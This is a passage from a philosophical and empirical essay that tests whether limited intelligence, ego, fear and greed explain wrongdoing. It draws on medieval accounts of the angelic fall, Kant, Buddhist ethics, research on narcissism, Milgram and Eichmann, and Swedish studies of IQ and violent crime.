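Aquinas also has to make the lapse believable. Wood criticises Scott MacDonald's modern account, in which the angels fail to attend to their belief that God is the highest good. MacDonald's everyday example is a man who goes for coffee with a colleague because he isn't thinking about his promise to take his children to the park. Wood finds this natural when little is at stake, but not when an angel is deciding its eternal future. He compares MacDonald's explanation to saying that a museum visitor tried to steal the *Mona Lisa* because he happened not to think about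 the guards. Some of Aquinas's followers made the difficulty worse. In the Thomist position set out in *The Angelic Will*, fallen angels never repent because an angel sees everything involved in its choice at a single glance. It's hard to see how such a mind could overlook the most important consideration.

### Does the mind fail first, or the will?

Hoffmann calls theories intellectualist if they explain free action mainly by the intellect, and voluntarist if they explain it mainly by the will. Among medieval views, strict intellectualism is the closest to the limited-intelligence account. Strict intellectualists held that the will follows whatever the intellect judges best, so an evil choice requires some earlier defect in thinking.

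That raises two problems when the wrongdoer is an angel. Most of these thinkers believed that angels couldn't make mistakes before their first evil choice, so the defect has no obvious source. They also believed that angels didn't control what they knew. Godfrey of Fontaines, one of the strictest, said that the object an angel has in mind causes its choice. Hoffmann thinks Godfrey never explains how this leaves the angel any freedom. If it leaves none, Lucifer fell because of what he happened to have in mind, so he was unlucky rather than wicked. Critics of intellectualism complained that it reduced moral evil to a mistake, and in 1277 Church authorities condemned several intellectualist propositions.

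John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who wrote around 1300, was a voluntarist. Voluntarists put the failure of the will before any failure of understanding, and Scotus tried to show how an angel's will could go wrong while its understanding was perfectly sound (Hoffmann, *Voluntarist and Intermediary Accounts of the Angelic Fall*, 2020). He adopted Anselm's two inclinations, one toward justice and one toward advantage. According to *The Affection for Justice and the Affection for Advantage* (2010), every act of will comes from one or the other. On Scotus's account, Lucifer had no false belief about God or himself. He began by loving union with God, which is good to love, but this love became excessive because he came to love the union as his own advantage (Moral Apologetics, *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2*).

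Scotus also borrowed Anselm's idea of an angel that is inclined to its own advantage but not to justice. Such an angel would pursue its advantage as far as it could. Scotus doesn't think this would be a sin, because nothing in the angel could hold the desire back. The inclination to justice makes restraint possible, and only a being that can restrain itself is to blame when it doesn't. So intelligence alone wouldn't make a being harmless. However clever it was, an angel with no inclination to justice could take whatever it wanted from everyone else and still be innocent.

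The usual complaint against voluntarism is that it makes the evil choice arbitrary. Scotus can say that Lucifer's will caused the choice, but not why Lucifer chose evil and the archangel Michael didn't. But his rivals can't do much better. Hoffmann finds that all the medieval thinkers he studied end up treating a perverse choice as having no ultimate explanation. Augustine had already said that the first evil act has only a "deficient cause", which, as Hoffmann's summary on PhilPeople explains, means that it has no explanation. Hoffmann's *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism* reaches a similar conclusion about Aquinas, that all the angels acted for reasons but nobody can fully explain why some acted for inadequate ones.

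Most of these thinkers still rejected what Hoffmann calls "clear-eyed evildoing", because they thought that something goes wrong in the mind whenever someone sins. But his standard is high, since the agent must be fully aware that the act is evil and that it will harm the agent. Wrongdoing can be clear-eyed in a more ordinary sense, when someone who is neither ignorant nor overpowered by passion chooses what they know to be wrong. The man who spends his flatmate's rent money could do wrong in this sense even if he never loses any money by it.

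A story about angels can't prove that unexplained choices exist, and someone who thinks every event has a sufficient cause will insist that Lucifer and Michael must have differed in some way beforehand. Perhaps they did, but the difference needn't have been in intelligence or passion. One of them might have cared less about justice, and that possibility is a problem for the view that limited intelligence causes wrongdoing.

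### Is pride ego without the feeling?

A defender of the account could object that the angel was never free of ego, since Lucifer's sin is traditionally called pride.

Aquinas went through the list of sins and concluded that a being without a body could be guilty only of pride and envy. Lust and gluttony need a body, and so does sloth, which he describes as a reluctance to do spiritual exercises because they tire the body. Anger involves passion, so demons are angry only in a metaphorical sense. They also have no use for money, which rules out greed. Pride means refusing to be subject to a superior when one should be. Envy follows from it, because an angel that wants to be uniquely excellent will see anyone else's excellence as an obstacle. Aquinas explicitly describes this envy as a will that resists another's good, not as a passion.

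The proud angel isn't deluded about its importance either. Aquinas argues that Satan can't have wanted to be God's equal, since he knew this was impossible. It would also have meant becoming a different kind of thing and so ceasing to be himself, which is why a donkey doesn't want to be a horse. In *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of another of Aquinas's works, pride is the wish "to rule others, and not to have one's own will ruled".

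The objection is partly right. Ego does come back, but as an order of priorities in which the angel puts its own will first, and this need not involve any feeling. That makes the limited-intelligence account harder to apply. If ego is a feeling, a being can lack it and still be proud in Aquinas's sense. If ego includes any tendency to put one's own will above a rule one ought to follow, a being without ego will do little wrong, but that is nearly true by definition. Showing that a being had no emotions also wouldn't establish that it lacked ego in this wider sense.

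### Kant on ranking the moral law second

Immanuel Kant moved the problem from angels to ordinary people in *Religion Within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). He thought that everyone, even the most wicked, knows the moral law and feels some respect for it. Everyone also has self-love, the wish to satisfy their own inclinations and be happy. Since good and bad people have both motives, Kant concluded that they must differ in which motive they put first, following the other only when the first allows it.

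Suppose two accountants have each reported every loss for twenty years. The first would quit rather than lie, while the second would lie to keep her job. Their records are identical so far, but the second has what Kant calls an evil heart. Kant noticed that people can often be honest out of self-love, since telling the truth spares them the worry of keeping their lies consistent. He quotes a member of the British Parliament who said that every man has his price, and thinks that if this is true, nobody is good.

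Kant distinguishes three degrees of evil: frailty, which is weakness of will; impurity, which is needing an incentive besides the moral law, such as reputation, to do one's duty; and wickedness, which is ranking other motives above the moral law. He counts only wickedness as deliberate guilt. He calls the underlying tendency radical evil because it corrupts the root of all a person's principles, not because it makes people do especially dreadful things.

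Kant also rejects the two sources of evil named in the limited-intelligence account, natural desires and a lack of ability. He argues that our natural desires are innocent in themselves, that we didn't choose to have them, and that they give us the chance to show virtue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* explains that we need instincts such as self-preservation and the sex drive to survive and flourish. Kant rules out a lack of ability because he thinks evil could have sprung only from something already morally evil, "not from mere limitations in our nature".

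Ego and fear do have a place in Kant's theory. People judge whether they are happy by comparing themselves with others, which Kant points out takes reason. At first they want only to be equal. Then they worry that others will get above them, and this gradually becomes a craving to be above the others. Envy and spite grow from this rivalry, and Kant calls them vices of culture. So on his view, some of the worst human motives depend on a degree of intelligence that other animals lack.

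Kant also leaves the origin of evil unexplained. If evil is a free choice, nothing earlier can have forced it, and he says that its ultimate ground is inscrutable. The Bible blames the first evil on a fallen angel, a spirit who had no temptations of the flesh to excuse him, and Kant takes this as a way of admitting that we can't understand how evil began. *Kant’s Idealized Imputation of the Propensity to Evil in Religion* (2025) notes a related and common charge, that an innate tendency to evil isn't compatible with freedom. Kant replies that the tendency is innate only in the sense that we must suppose it to be there before any particular choice, and that each person is still its author. His reply is obscure, but one can accept that people knowingly rank self-love first without accepting his theory of how they came to do so.

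### Does anyone do evil for its own sake?

Kant thought people break the moral law only for the sake of something else they want, never because breaking it is wrong. He thought a being motivated by opposition to the law would be devilish, and he denied that humans can be like that.

Many readers find Kant's denial that humans can do evil for its own sake too optimistic. Formosa reports in *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil* that John Silber thought it so mistaken that it justified rejecting Kant's whole moral theory. Emil Fackenheim described the Holocaust as evil for the sake of evil. Berel Lang argued more cautiously that the Nazis carried out genocide at least partly because it was wrong, and he took their shame and their inventions as signs that they knew it was. Kant's own examples also pose a problem for his view, since they include massacres from which, he says, nobody gained anything.

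Formosa replies that hiding a crime shows at most that the criminals knew it was wrong, not that the wrongness attracted them. If some Nazis believed their own racial doctrines, they didn't know they were doing wrong. A sadist isn't a clear counterexample either, because he hurts people for pleasure, which Kant would count as self-love.

Formosa thinks Kant's theory leaves room for something close to the kind of wrongdoing Kant ruled out. Kant says the moral law humiliates people who think too highly of themselves. Someone might resent the law for this and break it out of spite, against all their other interests. Others might find an act exciting just because it is forbidden. Both would still feel some respect for the law, which is all motivational internalism requires. Formosa argues only that such cases are possible, and he doubts they explain much large-scale evil.

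Kant could say that this is self-love too, because the rebel enjoys the excitement. But he would have to stretch "self-love" until it covers every motive for wrongdoing, as people can do with "greed".

Knowingly doing wrong doesn't require a love of evil, so the limited-intelligence account has a problem even if Kant was right about devils. Formosa describes a thief who steals whenever he can get away with it. The thief agrees that stealing is wrong and would feel wronged if somebody stole from him. He doesn't want everyone to steal, but he wants an exception for himself. Some of Kant's interpreters, including Henry Allison, think such a person must be deceiving himself, and Kant does say that people "humbug" themselves about their motives. Formosa answers that the thief needs to deceive himself only if he tries to justify the exception, not if he admits that he is in the wrong and values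 his own interests more.

This thief is easy to imagine, but it's harder to say how many real wrongdoers are like him. Kant thought the many terrible examples in history made a formal proof of human evil unnecessary. He pointed to travellers' reports of cruelty, to friends who secretly enjoy each other's misfortunes, and to states that are always ready for war. But he admitted that we can't observe the principles people act on, sometimes not even our own. We can learn from his examples that people often do terrible things, but not how many of those people knew they were doing wrong.

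## How much wrongdoing do ego, fear and greed explain?

The older theory closest to the limited-intelligence account is Buddhist. The Buddha taught that all wrongdoing grows from greed, hatred and delusion, which Buddhists often call the three poisons. In *The Roots of Good and Evil*, a collection of early Buddhist texts with commentary, Nyanaponika (1978) writes that these three make up "the entire range of evil", from faint tendencies of the mind to the crudest acts. Both theories attribute wrongdoing to bad motives and a failure to understand.

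### Greed, hatred and delusion

A short discourse called *Roots* applies the theory to people who abuse power. A greedy man beats someone, locks him up, banishes him or takes his property, thinking "I have power. I want power." The Buddha then repeats the description for a man full of aversion (another translation of "hatred") and for a deluded man, so the same crime can come from any of the three. He compares greed, aversion and delusion to parasitic vines smothering a tree. To save the tree, someone has to dig up the vines, down to the rootlets, then chop them up and burn them.

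The Buddhist list and the modern one overlap a good deal. Greed is on both. Fear comes under hatred, which in Buddhist psychology includes anxiety and despair as well as anger. Ego comes mainly under delusion. Nyanaponika says the basic delusion is the belief in a lasting self, for whose sake people lust and hate. He also says greed and hatred never arise without delusion, and quotes the Buddha's teaching that abolishing ignorance abolishes every other unwholesome state. Socrates would have agreed with much of this.

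But delusion is different from low intelligence. Nyanaponika describes it as a failure to understand suffering, its cause, that it can end, and how to end it, rather than a lack of information about worldly subjects. He counts "sheer stupidity" as one form of delusion, alongside prejudice, dogmatism, fanaticism and conceit, which clever people can have too. He thinks a dull person who is generous and kind enough can escape delusion. He lists intelligence among the opposites of delusion, but also impartiality and equanimity, which intelligence tests don't measure.

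The remedy is also different. It begins with virtue, which means giving up the coarsest forms of greed and hatred, and continues with meditation and wisdom. Thinking harder probably wouldn't be enough because, according to a commentary that Nyanaponika translates, a greedy person hides the faults of what he wants, and a hater disparages the good qualities of what he hates. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. Buddhist training is supposed to weaken the wanting that biases the reasoning.

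As a general explanation of wrongdoing, however, the theory is almost impossible to disprove. Nyanaponika's synonyms for greed include liking, affection and the desire for children, and he counts disappointment as hatred. Such wide definitions help a monk notice greed in his own mind while it is still faint. But they would fit almost any crime, so we learn little by finding greed or hatred behind one. Ego, fear and greed in their ordinary senses are narrower and could leave some wrongs unexplained.

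### Baumeister's four roots

In his book *Evil*, the American social psychologist Roy Baumeister draws on psychology, criminology, history and anthropology to explain why ordinary people beat, torture and betray others. According to a summary by NCJRS (1997), an American criminal justice reference service, he found four root causes: desire for material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and sadistic pleasure. The first matches greed, and the second matches ego.

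Baumeister's list leaves out fear, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes counted among the three main causes of quarrel. Macmillan's *Evil*, the publisher's description of Baumeister's book, includes the example of betraying colleagues to the secret police, and people who do that are often afraid. Baumeister might group them with people who act for gain, since his chapter on greed, lust and ambition treats evil as a means to an end, and safety is an end. But that category would then include harming anyone for any further purpose, which is much broader than greed.

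Baumeister adds that whatever the root cause, the immediate cause is usually a breakdown of self-control. His example in *Human Evil* (2020) is alcohol, which weakens self-control in almost every way researchers have studied and is a well-established cause of violence. He doubts that the root causes will disappear soon, but thinks people can reduce violence by strengthening what restrains it. If he is right, people could do much less harm without becoming less greedy or proud.

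He also notes that what a victim can do depends on the root. A robber who wants money will usually stop once he has it, and a man who attacks over an insult may stop once his victim has satisfied his pride. An idealist who thinks his cause requires the victim's death is much harder to bargain with. A sadist can't be appeased at all, because he wants the victim to suffer.

We can use these differences to test explanations that stretch greed or ego to cover all wrongdoing. If someone claims that a killer was really greedy, we can ask whether he would have stopped for money. If he would not have, and they still call him greedy, the word no longer helps explain why he killed.

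Sadism is hard to explain by ego, fear or greed. *Everyday Sadism*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which people could blast an innocent opponent with noise, sometimes only after finishing a tedious counting task. People with several kinds of unpleasant personality were cruel when it took no effort. Only the sadists did the boring task first, and they turned up the noise when they realised that their opponent wouldn't fight back. Nobody had insulted or threatened them. Calling them greedy for pleasure would only mean that they did it because they wanted to.

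### What happens when someone insults a narcissist

Ego is the easiest of the three drives to study in a laboratory, because an experimenter can insult people and see how they react. Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996) reviewed the evidence on violence in *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression* and argued that it more often comes from people who think highly of themselves and meet someone who disputes that opinion. Many psychologists had believed for decades that low self-esteem causes violence.

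Bushman and Baumeister (1998), in *Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression*, tested this on 260 psychology students, half of them women. The students filled in questionnaires about self-esteem and narcissism. The narcissism questionnaire had true-or-false items such as "If I ruled the world it would be a much better place." Each student then wrote a paragraph about abortion, which the experimenter claimed another student would mark, though that student didn't exist. A coin flip decided whether the essay came back with high marks and the comment "No suggestions, great essay!" or with low marks and "This is one of the worst essays I have read!"

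Next, the students competed against this imaginary marker to press a button fastest. Before each round they chose how loud a noise their opponent would hear on losing, from 60 to 105 decibels, or no noise. They could also make it last longer by holding the button down. Bushman and Baumeister combined loudness and duration into a measure of aggression. They report only the first of the 25 rounds, because after that the students mostly copied the noise their opponent seemed to be setting for them.

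The insult made people more aggressive on average, and it affected narcissists most. The correlation between narcissism and aggression was 0.37 among insulted students and 0.18 among praised ones, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that narcissism accounted statistically for about 14% of the differences in aggression after an insult and 3% after praise. Self-esteem made no difference to aggression. The self-esteem questionnaire had worked badly with these students, so Bushman and Baumeister used another one in a second experiment, with 280 students, and again found that self-esteem made no difference.

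In the second experiment, half the students competed against the person who had marked their essay and half against a stranger. Among insulted students facing their critic, the correlation between narcissism and aggression was 0.25. Narcissists weren't reliably more aggressive than others towards a stranger or towards someone who had praised them. The test of this pattern fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this result is less secure than the first.

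Bushman and Baumeister think narcissists retaliate because they find criticism more threatening than other people do. The evidence from their data is mixed. Among insulted students who later faced their critic, narcissists had felt more threatened (a correlation of 0.33), but among those who later faced a stranger, narcissists had felt slightly less threatened (−0.15). The students rated the threat before learning whom they would face, so the correlations should have been similar in both groups.

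They conclude more broadly that the dangerous people are those who badly want to think they are superior, rather than those who already think so. This helps to define ego, since an arrogant man who shrugs off criticism may have plenty of self-regard but little of the ego that leads to violence.

Later research mostly supports them. *Looking again and harder for a link between low self-esteem and aggression* (2009) reports a reanalysis, a new noise experiment and a field study in which people could give someone a bad evaluation with real consequences. Narcissists were again more aggressive only after an insult, and only towards the person who had insulted them. This time self-esteem mattered too, because people high in both narcissism and self-esteem were the most aggressive.

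Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman combined 437 studies, with 123,043 participants, in *The link between narcissism and aggression* (2021). Narcissism had a correlation of 0.26 with aggression and 0.23 with violence. The correlation with aggression was 0.29 when participants had been provoked and 0.12 when they hadn't, so narcissists seem to be somewhat more aggressive even without provocation. The link also appeared among people whose narcissism was within the normal range, according to Ohio State News' *Narcissism linked to aggression in review of 437 studies* (2021).

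A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in narcissism are associated with about 7% of the variation in aggression. This doesn't mean that ego causes 7% of aggression. If an insult hurt everyone's pride equally and everyone retaliated equally, pride would cause all the retaliation, but the correlation would be zero because nobody would differ. The research gives good evidence that ego causes some aggression, but it doesn't show how much. Narcissism also has hardly any correlation with intelligence, so there is little reason to expect cleverer people to be less prone to this kind of aggression.

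### People who think they are doing right

Henderson points out in *Unmasking Malevolence* that, unlike the Brotherhood of Evil Mutants in the X-Men comics, real violent groups rarely call themselves evil, and their members often believe they are doing good. For this reason, Baumeister calls idealism the most tragic of his roots of evil. He thinks the people responsible for the highest death tolls of the twentieth century, in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China, believed they were doing what a perfect society required. He accepts that ideals can hide other motives. Some crusaders went for adventure or money, he says, but many sincerely thought they were doing God's work.

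How much wrongdoing greed explains therefore depends on what we count. Greed probably explains a large share if every shoplifted coat and false expense claim counts as one wrong, but idealism may explain more than greed if we count deaths. The leaders of those regimes also wanted power, though, and nobody can divide the deaths neatly between the two motives.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai go further than Baumeister, arguing that most violence is morally motivated. In *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, a chapter of their book *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they say that people hurt or kill to make a relationship what they think it ought to be. They connect most moral judgements to four motives: unity, hierarchy, equality and proportionality. For example, a father who beats a disobedient son might be enforcing hierarchy, and a gang that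 kills one rival for each of its own dead might be restoring equality. In a passage quoted in Kling's *A paragraph to ponder*, Rai writes that people are violent "because they feel they must be". By "moral" he means that they feel obliged to be violent, not that they are right.

This theory has the same weakness as one that calls everything greed. In a critical review, Knight (2015) describes how Fiske and Rai, in *Virtuous Violence*, explain why a man fires a gun during a bank robbery. They reason that armed robbery is a risky and inefficient way to get money, so the robber must want standing among his peers, revenge on his rivals or justice for some wrong. But wanting standing among one's peers looks a lot like ego, and plenty of people choose inefficient ways to get money. If the theory counts even this robber as acting morally, it's hard to say whom it would exclude.

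Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them* describes experiments in which Rai and his colleagues separated moral from selfish violence. Dehumanisation, which means regarding people as less than human, made participants more willing to harm someone for gain, as a robber does, but not more willing to harm someone they thought deserved it. If people only used morality to excuse violence motivated by greed, dehumanisation should have increased their willingness to do both.

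Rai's explanation is that people who want to punish someone need the victim to be able to understand and suffer. If attackers already know that their victims are human, the limited-intelligence account can't blame their violence on a failure to recognize this, and greater intelligence wouldn't stop them by helping them see it.

Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, take a different view of how much attackers understand. They combined existing studies covering 128,022 participants, surveyed 3,773 people in connection with four violent conflicts and ran an experiment on 753 Americans. They found that dehumanisation is more than strong dislike, that people often mean it literally and that it can increase support for violence. They also argue that it is compatible with morally motivated violence, because someone who believes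 that a group is depraved and can never change may think that killing its members is a duty. They measured support for violence, which is much more common than violence itself. But if they are right, many idealists have a false belief about their victims, and the limited-intelligence account is still partly right.

Correcting the belief might take a willingness to look at evidence rather than more intelligence. Landry and colleagues note that devout Nazis knew that Jews were biologically human but thought that they lacked the moral qualities of true humans. Any Nazi with a Jewish neighbour had evidence against that view.

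One way to test whether idealists are acting from ego, fear or greed is to see whether they hold on to the ideal when doing so hurts them. *The Three Kinds of Evil*, an online essay, compares two American politicians who defended racial segregation. George Wallace took up segregation when it helped his career and later dropped it, while James Eastland stayed committed after it had stopped serving his interests. Ambition explains Wallace well but not Eastland. Eastland could still have been too proud to admit he had been wrong. That explanation can also be tested, at least in principle, because a man who holds a view only out of pride should give it up if he can do so without losing face.

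### Obedience

Some people do serious harm without hatred, profit or much conviction, because someone in charge tells them to. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, published the best-known experiment on this in 1963. He recruited 40 men for what he said was a study of memory and learning, and paid each of them $4.50 for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

Each man played the teacher, and an accomplice of Milgram's played the learner. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to shock him, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 volts each time, up to 450. The shocks weren't real, but the teachers didn't know that. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, beginning with "Please continue"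 and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Before the experiment, Milgram asked Yale students to predict how many of the teachers would give the maximum shock, and they said at most 3%. In fact 26 of the 40 (65%) did, and Ellis notes in *What Is Evil* that all 40 went to at least 300 volts.

Greed can't explain why the men in Milgram's experiment obeyed, because they had already been paid. Sadism doesn't explain it either, since many of them sweated, trembled and begged the experimenter to stop. Milgram concluded that people under an authority can come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do.

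The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree that people give up their own judgement. They think the teachers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science. They call this engaged followership. Part of their evidence is that the last phrase, the only one that is plainly an order, works worst. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2006, nobody who heard that phrase carried on.

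This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only the most reluctant people hear the last phrase. To avoid this problem, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney ran a milder online version in 2014. Volunteers had to choose insulting words to describe increasingly likeable groups, and each volunteer heard only one kind of phrase. Those told that the research needed them to continue went further than those told that they had no choice. The result suggests that a good cause can move people more than an order, although choosing insulting words is much less serious than giving a man what seems to be a 450-volt shock.

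Perhaps the teachers were afraid of the experimenter's disapproval, or wanted to look like good volunteers, which would be a mild kind of ego. The sternest phrase didn't work best, as it should have if they were simply afraid. But when Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of the teachers went to the end, which fits a fear of disapproval because it is easier to disappoint someone who isn't there. Fear of embarrassment probably explains some of the obedience, but this ordinary fear is very different from the fear of attack that Gawdat uses to explain why leaders arm themselves.

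### Was Eichmann thoughtless?

The SS officer Adolf Eichmann organized the transport of millions of Jews to ghettos and death camps. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she described a man who spoke in clichés and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. He complained at length to his Israeli interrogator, a Jew who had fled Germany, about never reaching a higher rank in the SS, and apparently expected sympathy. He could also give a roughly correct version of Kant's main moral principle and said he had tried to live by it.

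Arendt called this condition thoughtlessness, meaning a failure to think about what one is doing, and insisted that it was different from stupidity. Eichmann could plan train timetables across a continent at war, but in her view he didn't stop to ask what the trains were for. She thought he had no motives apart from wanting to get ahead in his career. She later generalised the idea in *The Life of the Mind*, writing that most evil is done by people who "never make up their minds to ..." (quoted in Malik, 2015, *Why do jihadis seem so evil*).

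Arendt's Eichmann partly fits the limited-intelligence account. He has ambition, which is close to ego and greed, and he lacks understanding. But he doesn't lack intelligence, and a more intelligent Eichmann might have been just as thoughtless and organized the deportations more efficiently.

Malik raises a difficulty for this kind of explanation when he discusses people who join jihadist groups. Researchers often point out that these recruits aren't very different from anyone else. Malik replies that they are different, because they are jihadis, and asks how such ordinary people come to commit mass murder. Similarly, many people are ambitious and rarely reflect on their work, but hardly any of them organize a genocide. Something else must have set Eichmann apart, even if it was only the regime he worked for.

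The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth argues that Eichmann acted from conviction and that Arendt misjudged him. For *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), she studied the papers he wrote while hiding in Argentina and the recordings and transcripts of his talks there in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he regretted nothing and that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted. He described himself as both a cautious bureaucrat and a fanatical fighter for his people. In Stangneth's view, Eichmann played the dull official at his trial in Jerusalem to save his life.

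He might have exaggerated in Argentina too, since he was talking to Nazi sympathisers who would admire him for it. But his conduct during the war supports Stangneth. In July 1944 Hungary's head of state, Miklós Horthy, stopped the deportation of Hungarian Jews. Eichmann kept the leaders of Budapest's Jewish council in his office all day so they couldn't warn Horthy, while his men put about 1,200 prisoners from the Kistarcsa camp on a train to Auschwitz. A man who never thought about what he was doing, or who only followed instructions, wouldn't have devised that plan.

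If Stangneth is right, Eichmann was an idealist in Baumeister's sense. One could still describe him as frightened, because Nazi doctrine presented Jews as a deadly threat to Germany. This description is very hard to disprove, since the doctrine counted every Jew as a threat, including infants and prisoners, and no evidence of harmlessness would have reassured a believer. It also treats fear as the root cause, when his fear would have come from believing the doctrine. Calming it would have required changing his mind first.

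Arendt's idea could be right even if Eichmann is a poor example of it, and it may fit the clerks and railwaymen who worked under people like him better than it fits him. But nobody recorded what most of them thought, so we can't say how many were thoughtless, how many agreed with the policy and how many were afraid to refuse.

### Bonhoeffer on stupidity

Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a Lutheran pastor who joined the German resistance, seems at first to agree completely with Gawdat that the trouble is human stupidity. In an essay for his friends at the end of 1942, a little over two years before the Nazis executed him, he argued that stupidity is a more dangerous enemy of the good than malice. People can expose malice and, if necessary, stop it by force. But reasons have no effect on a stupid person, who refuses to believe facts that contradict his opinions and becomes aggressive when pressed.

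Bonhoeffer, however, used "stupidity" to mean a human failing, not an intellectual one. He had noticed that some people with very quick minds were stupid and some slow people were not. Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century and once Arendt's teacher, joined the Nazi party in 1933, and few people would say he did so because he was bad at reasoning. Bonhoeffer also noticed that people who live alone show this failing less often than those who live in groups, and he concluded that it is a social problem. He wrote that when a political or religious movement suddenly gains power, many people give up their independence and repeat its slogans, until talking to them feels like dealing with the slogans rather than with a person.

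Many of these people are surely afraid of the new rulers or hope to gain from them. People who repeat slogans out of fear or greed know that they are doing it, so they should talk differently to a trusted friend, whereas Bonhoeffer's account predicts that people who are stupid in his sense will say the same things in private. In an open society, researchers could find out which is happening by asking people anonymously, but this is much harder under a dictatorship.

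Bonhoeffer thought that only liberation, not teaching, could cure stupidity, and that people usually had to be freed first from the power that had caused it. The fall of the Nazi regime soon tested this idea. In surveys by the American occupation authorities between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47% of Germans still said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out, though they no longer had anything to fear from the regime or to gain by praising it.

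## Do more intelligent people behave better?

Bonhoeffer concluded from the people around him that quick-witted people could be stupid and slow ones sensible. Researchers have since compared intelligence test scores with criminal records, personality questionnaires and political attitudes. If limited intelligence causes wrongdoing, people with higher scores should do much less of it.

Early criminologists thought they had shown that more intelligent people behave better. According to the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence and Crime*, fifty studies between 1910 and 1914 classed an average of 51% of delinquents in institutions as "feebleminded". In 1931 the American criminologist Edwin Sutherland compared adult offenders with army draftees, found nearly identical scores, and concluded that intelligence wasn't an important cause of crime. Later research has found that offenders score about 8 to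 10 IQ points below other people, though most are still well within the normal range.

### Violent crime in Sweden

Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where military service was compulsory and nearly every young man took an intelligence test at about 18. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime...*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with their convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2009. They counted offences such as homicide, assault, robbery, arson and threats, but not sexual offences. The scores ran from 1 to 9 with an average of 5, and two points equal one standard deviation, or about 15 IQ points.

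They then looked more closely at 119,195 pairs of full brothers. Of these men, 6.6% had at least one violent conviction. The convicted men had an average score of 3.9, compared with 5.2 for the others, and conviction rates fell with each step up the scale.

Frisell and colleagues used a probit model, in which each man has a hidden tendency towards violent crime, these tendencies follow a bell curve, and a man is convicted if his tendency passes a threshold. Among the full brothers, each extra point of ability went with a tendency 0.19 standard deviations lower. If men have a 5% risk, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above their average tendency. For similar men who score two points higher, which is one standard deviation of intelligence, the threshold is 1.645 + 0.38 = 2.025 standard deviations above average. Only about 2.1% of a bell curve lies beyond that, so their risk is 2.1%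 instead of 5%.

This doesn't show that intelligence caused the fall, because the link could be due to confounding. For example, parents who neglect their sons might both hold back their test scores and make them more violent, even if neither affected the other. Adjusting for family income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the town hardly changed the coefficient (from −0.19 to −0.18), but those are crude measures of a childhood. Brothers who grow up together share much more, so Frisell and colleagues also compared each man with his brother. The coefficient shrank to −0.10. On this figure, two extra points lower a 5% risk only to about 3.3%.

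Some of the drop from −0.19 to −0.10 comes from measurement error. A man's score depends partly on luck, such as how well he slept the night before. Brothers tend to have similar abilities, so luck makes up more of the difference between their scores than between strangers' scores, which weakens any relationship with crime. Frisell and colleagues calculated what the coefficient between brothers would be if luck were the only reason for the drop. It would be −0.17 if luck accounted for 10% of the variation in scores, and −0.14 if it accounted for 20%. Luck would have to account for 30 to 40% to produce −0.10, which is implausible for a test like this. They concluded that family background explains part of the relationship but not most of it.

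Comparing brothers removes the influence of things they share more closely than they share intelligence, such as their parents' income, but not of traits that run in families about as strongly as intelligence does. Frisell and colleagues name impulsiveness as one of these traits. If impulsive men do worse on tests and also get into more fights, the relationship between intelligence and violence could appear in every comparison between brothers even if better reasoning prevented no fights.

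Even if the whole difference between brothers is due to intelligence, raising a man's intelligence by one standard deviation would cut his risk by about a third. This is a worthwhile reduction, but it is far too small to support the removal claim, which is that curing limited intelligence would remove most wrongdoing. One could put a much higher intelligence into the formula and get a risk close to zero, but this would be a guess, since nobody fitted the formula to minds beyond the human range.

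Differences between men and women also suggest that intelligence isn't the main influence on violence. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions*, studied nearly 2.4 million Swedes born between 1958 and 1980. Of the 3.9% who had a violent conviction, 89% were men, even though men and women have roughly the same average intelligence. The 1% in the title had three or more violent convictions each, and were more likely to have personality disorders and problems with drugs or alcohol than people with one or two.

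### Do cleverer offenders escape arrest?

Court records include only people who got caught, so perhaps intelligent people commit just as many crimes but are better at hiding them. Frisell and colleagues suspect that differences in who gets caught and convicted explain part of their result, because less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify, more truthful, and worse at handling interrogations and trials.

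Researchers can test whether offenders have lower average IQs only because the less intelligent ones get caught by asking people about crimes the police never heard of. In *IQ and delinquency*, Moffitt and Silva (1988) compared 13-year-olds in New Zealand who had police records with others who had broken the law without getting one. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than children who had not broken the law. In *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018) followed young Americans into adulthood and found that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. These findings are compatible because adults have more chances than 13-year-olds to talk their way out of trouble, and intelligence can help offenders avoid arrest without this explaining the whole IQ gap between offenders and other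 people.

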